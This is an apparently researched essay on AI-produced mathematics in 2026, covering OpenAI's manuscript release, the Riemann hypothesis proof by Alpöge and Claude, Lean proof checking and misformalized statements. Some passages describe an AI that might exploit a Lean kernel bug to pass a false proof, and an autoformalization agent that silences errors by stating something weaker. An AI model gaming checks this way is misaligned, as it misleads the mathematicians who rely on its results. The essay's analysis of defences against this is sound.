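News reports count the results differently. OpenAI's repository listed 722 manuscripts in 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so 372 is the better estimate of how many problems the release addresses. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, leaving 719. Understanding AI's figure of 706 "significant results" matches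 neither total.

According to the repository, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 families amount to about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems posed. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples. Most open problems also require general proofs, as Adamczewski argued.

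One of the most striking results improves the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and n columns, the work grows roughly as n to some power, and the best known exponent fell from about 2.37 to 2.25. thezvi quotes a summary that calls this potentially the most useful result of the set, although nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

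Another result answers David Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, for fractions. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, the new proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average compute per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. But about eleven problems were tried for each family published, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each family cost more like $1,000 to $11,000, not counting refereeing. Some of the best-known results also required more than the standard procedure. Free Press Journal lists among these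 a result on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the Millennium problems.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, but the three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without Lean proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The article also reports that mathematicians protested the way OpenAI published the work.

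On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of a widely held assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be, and a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. The Yang–Mills proof covers half of another Millennium problem. A committee of outside experts accepted it in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

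### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a given number. For a trillion, it predicts about 37.6 billion and is off by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large such errors can get.

The answer depends on where the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero. If no zero has a real part above a, apart from some well-understood exceptions, then the error below x is at most about x^a, give or take smaller factors. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the other zeros have real part exactly 1/2, which would limit the error for a trillion to about a million. The October release had proved the bound with a = 7/8, which for a trillion allows an error of about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes itself. The bound becomes more informative as x grows. Mathematicians still considered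 the result extraordinary, because nobody had proved such a bound for any a below 1.

Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. His four-page note is the main evidence for what he and Claude each contributed, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes it at length. Alpöge steered the work towards what turned out to be the right setting. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for function fields, algebraic systems that resemble the whole numbers but are easier to handle. The classic proof of that version uses a kind of "multiplicity" that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude supplied a substitute, a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish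 line".

The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to a timeline that Claude compiled. The start date coincidentally fell on the day of OpenAI's release. The 17 million lines of Lean fill 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science. Alpöge also tried to produce the proof as an ordinary paper, which passed 250,000 pages.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison seems fair, so the proof is a different kind of evidence from the October results, nearly all of which came from a single prompt to a single agent. It doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof alone, or that another mathematician could have guided Claude to it.

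Twelve days later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, along with a computer-checked proof. An internal model found the argument. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

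### More theorems, cheaper theorems, faster fields

People who say that AI is accelerating mathematics may mean that it produces more theorems, that each theorem takes fewer resources to prove, or that whole fields advance faster.

The first claim is true. Aletheia produced four new results from 700 problems in December 2025, and ten months later OpenAI's model produced 372 families of results from about 4,000. The rise in the success rate from 0.6% to 9% doesn't measure how much AI improved at mathematics, because the two lists contained different problems and success meant different things. OpenAI itself decided which of its results were significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a success rate of 45%. It is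 hard to see why the rate would fall so far unless the list had changed.

OpenAI hasn't published a list of the problems the model failed to solve, which would be more useful than any single success rate. Sutherland has asked for the list, saying that publishing it is how open science works. Without it, nobody can tell whether the model solves a small share of problems in every field or nearly all the problems in a few fields and none elsewhere. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. A system that helps choose its own questions may favour ones it can answer.

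The selection includes some harder problems, however. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems ranked most important, or 18%, which is twice the overall rate. But AI systems compiled the ranking, and importance isn't the same as difficulty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the unit distance result as proof that AI can make a highly significant contribution, but not as a measure of how often it does.

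The figures also support the claim that theorems are getting cheaper, if we count only computing. A few hundred dollars for a research result is far less than a mathematician's salary for the weeks or months that such work can take. But prices range from about $200 for an average August result to millions for Navier–Stokes. These figures exclude the cost of training the model, and the time experts spend reading the proofs may soon cost more than finding them.

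Evidence that whole fields are advancing faster is weaker. The best example is the unit distance result. By August, OpenAI could list five papers that followed from it, including one by Bloom and three colleagues that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. That is quick for mathematics, but five papers are a small sample, and nobody has measured whether the field as a whole is moving faster.

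We would also need to know what would have happened without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo became public. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, called the proof credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, AI may have brought the theorem forward by months rather than decades.

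The burst of results in 2026 may also partly reflect a backlog. Alpöge's August experiment suggests that models could already solve some problems that nobody had tried them on. Once people have tried strong models on every well-known question, the rate of new results could drop until better models arrive.

### What forecasters expected

Most of the forecasts on record were too cautious. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports. In October, Tao suggested that people and AI together might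 prove it by 2050. Alpöge and Claude were working on it that month.

These misses don't all count equally. Events given a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise can't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. But the outcome does favor a forecaster who said 50% over them by a factor of five. Tao only speculated about when a proof might come, and he gave no probability. His remark is still striking because he knows both the mathematics and the AI systems so well, yet he was thinking in decades a few weeks before the proof appeared.

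Whether a forecast was right also depends on its wording. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers awarding a prize, so a forecaster who gave almost no chance to a prize for the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was right, even though the proof exists.

Public tests gave forecasters little warning of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In June, the best system in First Proof passed six problems whose human proofs were at most eight pages long, and Castelvecchi's article carried the headline that humans outperform AI. OpenAI released its proof three months later. The June test had excluded unreleased models and capped each run at 24 hours, while OpenAI used an unreleased model and ran thousands of agents for more than three days. Forecasters using the public scores had to guess how much a newer model and far more compute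 would help.

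## What does a computer check of a proof guarantee?

No one has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and perhaps no one will. But on 21 November 2026, the day after Alpöge released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly declared "full confidence" that it is correct. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reprinted the declaration in full.

Confidence in a checked proof depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to establish the intended theorem. For a Lean proof, that includes the kernel, the logic and its axioms, the definitions in the theorem, and the software and hardware that run the check. Failures in different parts of the trusted base can have very different consequences.

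### What has to be right

A flawed kernel might accept an invalid proof. One flaw can be enough to prove anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who gets the kernel to accept 0 = 1 can then prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. But correct proofs don't depend on the flaw, so once the developers repair the kernel, those proofs will pass again and only the proofs that relied on it will fail.

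A flaw in the logic would be worse, because even a perfectly programmed checker would accept false theorems if Lean's rules and axioms contradicted one another. As *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts, Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that this can't happen unless a certain set theory is contradictory. That theory consists of the standard axioms plus the assumption that some extremely large infinite sets exist, and set theorists have studied such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. A more ordinary risk is that someone adds an axiom to a project, perhaps even the theorem the project is supposed to prove. Lean has a command that reveals this by listing the axioms a theorem depends on.

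A wrong definition leaves the proof valid but changes the theorem, and no kernel can detect that.

Finally, a correct kernel can still run incorrectly, because it relies on a compiler, a library for handling large numbers, and memory chips that occasionally flip a bit. Bugs in the software around the kernel can also make a bad proof look verified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical "proof" beside the blue check marks that Lean's editor uses for proved theorems. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 before the developers patched it.

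### Is it the right statement?

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. The joint declaration answers all four for the Riemann proof.

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is very short:

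```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, suppose the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the well-understood exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. Then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The condition `s ≠ 1` keeps that arbitrary value out of the hypothesis.)

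A contributor other than Alpöge had added this definition to mathlib years earlier "just for fun", according to the description of the change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Experts in Lean and number theory have since vetted the definition.

The definition of `riemannZeta` is more complicated, but a mathematician can confirm that it gives the right function without working through it. The same change to the library added proofs that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and that it equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... whenever the real part of s is greater than 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties. The wider project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) provides further evidence, because a badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems during that work. The project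 developed the theory of zeta and related functions far enough to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contains infinitely many primes.

### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. The complete proof exists only after a computer has run all the tactics that build it, which takes a powerful machine for a very large project. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

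Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same export file, a record of the finished proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that an isolated rebuild at MIT, where Andrew Sutherland ran the checks, matched byte for byte. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled the whole project, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. The matching files mean that everyone was checking the same proof, and they largely rule out hardware faults, because a random memory error on one machine wouldn't recur identically on dozens of others.

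The third question is whether the compiled code proves the statement that the experts vetted. It might not, because the project could have given a familiar name a different definition somewhere in the code.

To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. A program called comparator, which Lean's *Comparator* describes as a "trustworthy judge", then compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's project. Its users also specify which axioms a proof may use, and the Riemann proof needed only Lean's three standard ones. A second tool repeated the comparison, and both confirmed that the statements were identical.

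### Why the checkers read an inert file

Buzzard's fourth question is whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. Answering it requires keeping the project's code away from the checker, because compiling a Lean project runs programs contained in the project. Those programs can do anything other programs can, including deleting files or interfering with Lean. According to Lean's documentation, once an attack on a computer succeeds, no later check on that computer is meaningful.

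The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, though this doesn't imply that Claude or Alpöge meant to deceive anyone. Nobody could review 17 million lines in a day, so it made sense to use checks that would work even against an attacker.

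The checkers therefore worked from the export file, which contains definitions, statements and finished proofs as data. The joint declaration calls this file "inert" because a checker reads it but never runs anything in it. Malicious code in the project might have influenced its contents, but if the file contains a valid proof of the right statement, the theorem is true however the file was produced.

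Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the file. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes using 80 threads, according to Xataka. In Rubinstein's separate analysis, nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations, the individual definitions, theorems and other entries that make up the proof.

Using one program to check another's work can seem circular. But different people have written versions of the kernel in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. These are the checkers that now come with Lean:

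| Checker | Language | Independence | Proof of its own correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | The reference version | No |
| nanoda | Rust | Separate implementation | No |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Separate implementation | Yes, relative to set theory |
| con-ron | Rust | Translation of con-leche | Yes, by way of con-leche |

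### The false disproof of July 2026

Four months before the Riemann proof, two checkers had both accepted something false. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it by hand.

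On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to a programming error in the kernel, which omitted a check that Lean's rules require. The rules were sound. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reported the error with a much smaller example, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. They released a corrected version of Lean the same day (release notes, Lean, 2026).

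Nanoda had accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug that had already been reported and fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because the relevant part was copied from it. So the number of checkers matters less than how independent they are and whether people keep them up to date.

The developers added tests for the error and tightened several of the kernel's internal checks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them use an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search for further problems. It found more programming mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught and the developers fixed. The developers also made nanoda a default part of their public comparator service and began tracking nanoda's updates daily.

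Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, one of the best established. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found any in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, but that the developers introduced some in Lean 4 when they extended the kernel to make it faster. AI has since made bugs easier to find for both defenders and attackers.

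Kumar's disproof was a demonstration, and people who inspected it could find the trick. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* wagers that within a year an incorrect proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. An AI system under pressure to deliver a proof may find it easier to exploit a bug than to find a valid one. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen one try this without being asked. That is reassuring, but the checks shouldn't depend on it remaining true.

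### Two checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In his first attempt, which he began on 30 July, the checker justified each step in set theory as it went along. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow. He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, which has a single proof covering everything it could accept.

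That proof interprets Lean in terms of sets. In Lean, every object has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. The interpretation turns each type into a set and each object of that type into a member of the set. A false statement becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, the proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members. The main part of the argument shows that this interpretation is possible for any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts.

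The guarantee is "relative to set theory" because it assumes that the set theory used in the interpretation is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If the set theory is consistent, neither an ordinary programming mistake in con-leche's checking algorithm nor a hidden contradiction in Lean's logic could make a false theorem pass.

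There is some circularity, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A flaw in the kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. But that would undermine the Riemann result only if con-leche also had a flaw, Alpöge's proof triggered it, and the other checkers missed the problem too.

Compiler bugs are a more practical concern. Con-leche is written in Lean, and a bug in Lean's compiler could make the running program behave differently from the one that Breitner and Claude proved correct. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's.

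The joint declaration says the two checkers have a formal proof that they "cannot accept a false proof". In October, de Moura had called con-leche "not bulletproof" in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), because of the compiler and other software it needs to run. His description is more accurate, though in practice con-leche and con-ron together leave very little room for error.

The size of proofs may become a bigger problem than the reliability of checkers. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But one recent project contains more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of using external checkers doesn't scale to developments that large. The longest AI-generated proofs, which people are least able to read, could therefore be the hardest to cross-check.

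### Proofs without a formal check

The alternative to formal checking is to have experts or AI systems read the proof, which even excellent referees can find very hard. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99% sure" it was correct, as Xataka recounts. Hales responded by starting a project to formalize the proof, which took until 2014.

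About 45% of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, according to Xena. All three withdrawals were among the roughly 400 without it, a rate of a little under 1%. At that rate, we would expect two or three withdrawals among the manuscripts with Lean code, but there were none. However, the three withdrawals had a common cause, so this difference could easily be luck.

The true error rate among the unformalized manuscripts is probably higher than 1%, since an error leads to a withdrawal only after somebody finds it. thezvi argues that OpenAI's own verification must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. This argument is reasonable for the famous results but weaker for obscure ones, which few people are qualified to read or have a reason to read.

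AI graders are much cheaper than referees, but they can be unreliable on the problems where people most want help. Aletheia's Verifier had approved all the solutions to Erdős problems that mathematicians later graded, but more than two thirds were fundamentally flawed.

A grader that catches most errors can still approve more wrong proofs than correct ones if few of the proofs it receives are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader passes every correct proof and catches 95% of the wrong ones. If it grades 1,000 proofs of exercises and half are correct, it passes 500 correct proofs and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of the proofs it approves are wrong. On hard open problems, perhaps only 10 of the 1,000 are correct. The grader then passes those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so roughly five out of six approved proofs are wrong. A grader's accuracy on exercises is therefore a poor guide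 to its accuracy on open problems. A kernel is much less vulnerable to this problem, because millions of failed attempts don't make it more likely to accept a bad proof, unless the system producing them is searching for a bug.

A formal check also doesn't guarantee that the paper accompanying the code is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. So even if the Lean code proves the theorem, referees still need to check the paper that people would use to understand it.

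### Is the checker or the statement more likely to be wrong?

For the Riemann hypothesis, both seem very unlikely. A false proof would have had to get past the official kernel, two checkers with correctness proofs, and several independent programs. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero". The statement is also less likely to be wrong than most, because it is short, experts vetted it before the proof existed, and Mathlib contains theorems that determine which function it is about.

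Few other results have a statement this easy to trust. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code for these results covered the main theorem, so these aren't false proofs. But anyone who assumed that it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time. By comparison, the known false proofs that exploited bugs in Lean were demonstrations by people looking for bugs.

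The gap is widest for theorems that need many new definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which aren't in Mathlib, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If a mistake had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But if a mistake had only added something extra to the list, the theorem would still be true, though weaker than the one people wanted, and every checker would accept the proof.

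## How can a correct proof establish the wrong statement?

A formalization is faithful if it means the same as the informal statement it translates. Otherwise it is a misformalization, which can be hard to spot because the difference may lie only in the order of two symbols or in a convention that the code doesn't show.

### Small slips that change a theorem

"For every" and "there is" are quantifiers, and their order matters. This theorem is true:

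```
theorem bigger : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ C : Nat, n < C :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, by omega⟩
```

For every natural number n there is a larger C, because C can depend on n and we can choose C = n + 1. But `∃ C : Nat, ∀ n : Nat, n < C` means that a single C is larger than every natural number, including itself, which is false.

The unit distance conjecture depends on the same distinction. Erdős conjectured that there is a constant C such that n points never have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance one. If C could depend on n, the conjecture would be trivial, because C = log log n makes the bound n², which is more than the total number of pairs.

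Refuting the real conjecture only requires showing that every C fails for arbitrarily large n. A package on Reservoir, Lean's public package index, formalizes a one-page disproof by Alpöge that does this. Lean's leaderboard requires a stronger result, with a fixed δ > 0 and sets that have at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs. This is stronger because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a fixed δ eventually exceeds C/log log n, whatever the value of C. People could fairly describe either theorem as a disproof of the conjecture.

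A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions, like a program specification whose precondition admits no inputs, and this can be hard to see in formal code. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a large collection of Lean problem statements maintained by Google DeepMind, describes a faulty definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients. It required the coefficient of x^i to be odd for every i. But every polynomial has coefficient 0 beyond its highest power, as 3x + 1 does for x², x³ and so on, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been true whatever it claimed. The corrected definition checks coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs.

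That mistake came from one of many such conventions in Lean. Lean's functions must return a value for every input. The natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 and 2 − 5 both equal 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because the usual laws of subtraction and division include assumptions that exclude these cases. But "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is false for natural numbers in Lean, for example when a = 2 and b = 5.

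*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI translation into Lean that changed the meaning of a textbook statement. The original statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook implicitly assumed that the matrices were invertible, but the Lean version didn't require this. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. Three expert reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

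A definition may also have a famous name but mean something else. A group has polynomial growth if, for some C and d, at most C·n^d elements are within n steps of the starting point for every n ≥ 1. An early definition in the DeepMind collection required this for every n, including 0. The integers, with steps of one in either direction, have 2n + 1 elements within n steps. That is at most 3n when n is at least 1, but at n = 0 the count is 1 and the bound is 0. The integers, the simplest infinite group, therefore didn't have polynomial growth under that definition.

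Someone could also do this on purpose. The Lean community's guide warns that users can override the standard arithmetic operations and then "prove" something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. If the symbol `^` always returned 1, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ would become 1 + 1 = 1, which has no solutions. The comparison tools used on the Riemann proof catch such tricks, but only if someone supplies a trusted statement to compare with.

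### What did Erdős mean?

In November 2025, Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124, which is about sums of powers. The proof was valid, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained in a forum thread, Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions Erdős had posed. The harder version is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one is in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and without it the problem followed from a known result.

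The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the theorem held without it. The Lean code thus differed from the website, and the website differed from the 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997, in which case even a faithful translation would have missed what he meant.

Problem 728 had a similar flaw, but people corrected it before AI systems proved it. Writing n! for 1 × 2 × ... × n, the problem asks whether a!·b! can divide n!·(a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by more than C log n, and a and b are each at least a certain fraction of n. As written, this is easy. If a = b = n, both products equal n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. The corrected version also requires a + b to exceed n by less than a larger multiple of log n. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle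 proved such a version in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls the problem the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The correction relies on a guess about what Erdős meant, though a very plausible one, since he is unlikely to have asked a question with a one-line answer.

Such choices affect how people count successes. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine formal statements belong to seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. For one of those four, it proved a stronger result than Erdős had asked for, by refuting a weaker claim than his. Problem 741, one of the other three, uses the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers in a set, which mathematicians measure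 in several ways. The system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138. All nine proofs are correct, but the fair count of solved problems is four or five.

### Flawed benchmarks

Researchers test provers on sets of formal statements, and those sets contain mistakes too. For years the standard test was miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems differed. Sixteen problems were unprovable as stated because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Many others were too easy because they omitted part of the problem or supplied the answer that contestants had to find. Ospanov and colleagues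 corrected more than 300 Lean statements.

They also tested AI systems that had to start from the English text. The best pipeline solved about 36% of the problems when a proof counted only if it matched the original problem. We might have expected about 67%, since the best translator scored 97% and the best prover 69% in published results. On the corrected benchmark, the best pipeline reached 70%.

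In the DeepMind collection, which had grown to 7,559 statements, people have fixed 291 misformalizations. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Example | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated content, such as a lost assumption or wrong quantifier | Erdős 944 asks whether a certain graph exists, but the code fixed the set of points before asking for the graph | 140 |
| Overlooked Lean convention | Polynomial growth at n = 0 | 103 |
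| Assumption the source left unstated | A claim about all N, meant only for large N | 23 |
| Problem changed in retelling | "Equal to" in place of "at most" (Erdős 918) | 15 |
| Lean syntax | A misplaced parenthesis (Erdős 1054) | 9 |
| Mathematical error in the source | Erdős 728 | 1 |

About 87% of these errors arose in translation, and the rest were already in the source or came from something the source omitted. The true share of source errors may be higher, because a Lean expert who compares the code with the text won't find a mistake that is in both.

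An audit of 100 statements from a frozen version gives a better idea than the counts of how many errors remain. It found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could earn a prover undeserved credit, so the effect on benchmark scores was small, but an error rate of at least 14% is high for someone who wants to use a particular theorem.

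Errors can also be more common among solved problems than among all problems. An AI agent formalized the 492 conjectures about integer sequences in Adamczewski's tests. He expects the misformalized ones to be easier to resolve than the faithful ones. Shortly after the results appeared, a reader reported on a mailing list that one claimed disproof was "certainly false" because an agent had confused two sequences. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, agreed that people should check claims by hand before announcing them. However, people reviewed all 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved from the same set and found no misformalizations, though finding no errors in 44 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

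### How often are AI translations faithful?

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The easiest way to score it is to count how many translations compile, meaning that Lean accepts them as grammatical. But *Sage* (2026) points out that a statement can compile with a missing constraint or an empty placeholder.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 points out of 10. For the two newest models in the table below, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. The last column gives the share of all statements whose translation was rejected and then confirmed wrong in a further review. People did that review for the agent, and other AI models did it for the rest.

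| System | Compile | Judged faithful | Rejected and confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

The agent's tools included a search of Mathlib and error messages from Lean. When GPT-5.2 got the error messages as its only tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and were judged unfaithful also rose, from 9 to 76. A likely reason is that the agent keeps editing until the errors stop, and it can stop them by claiming something simpler.

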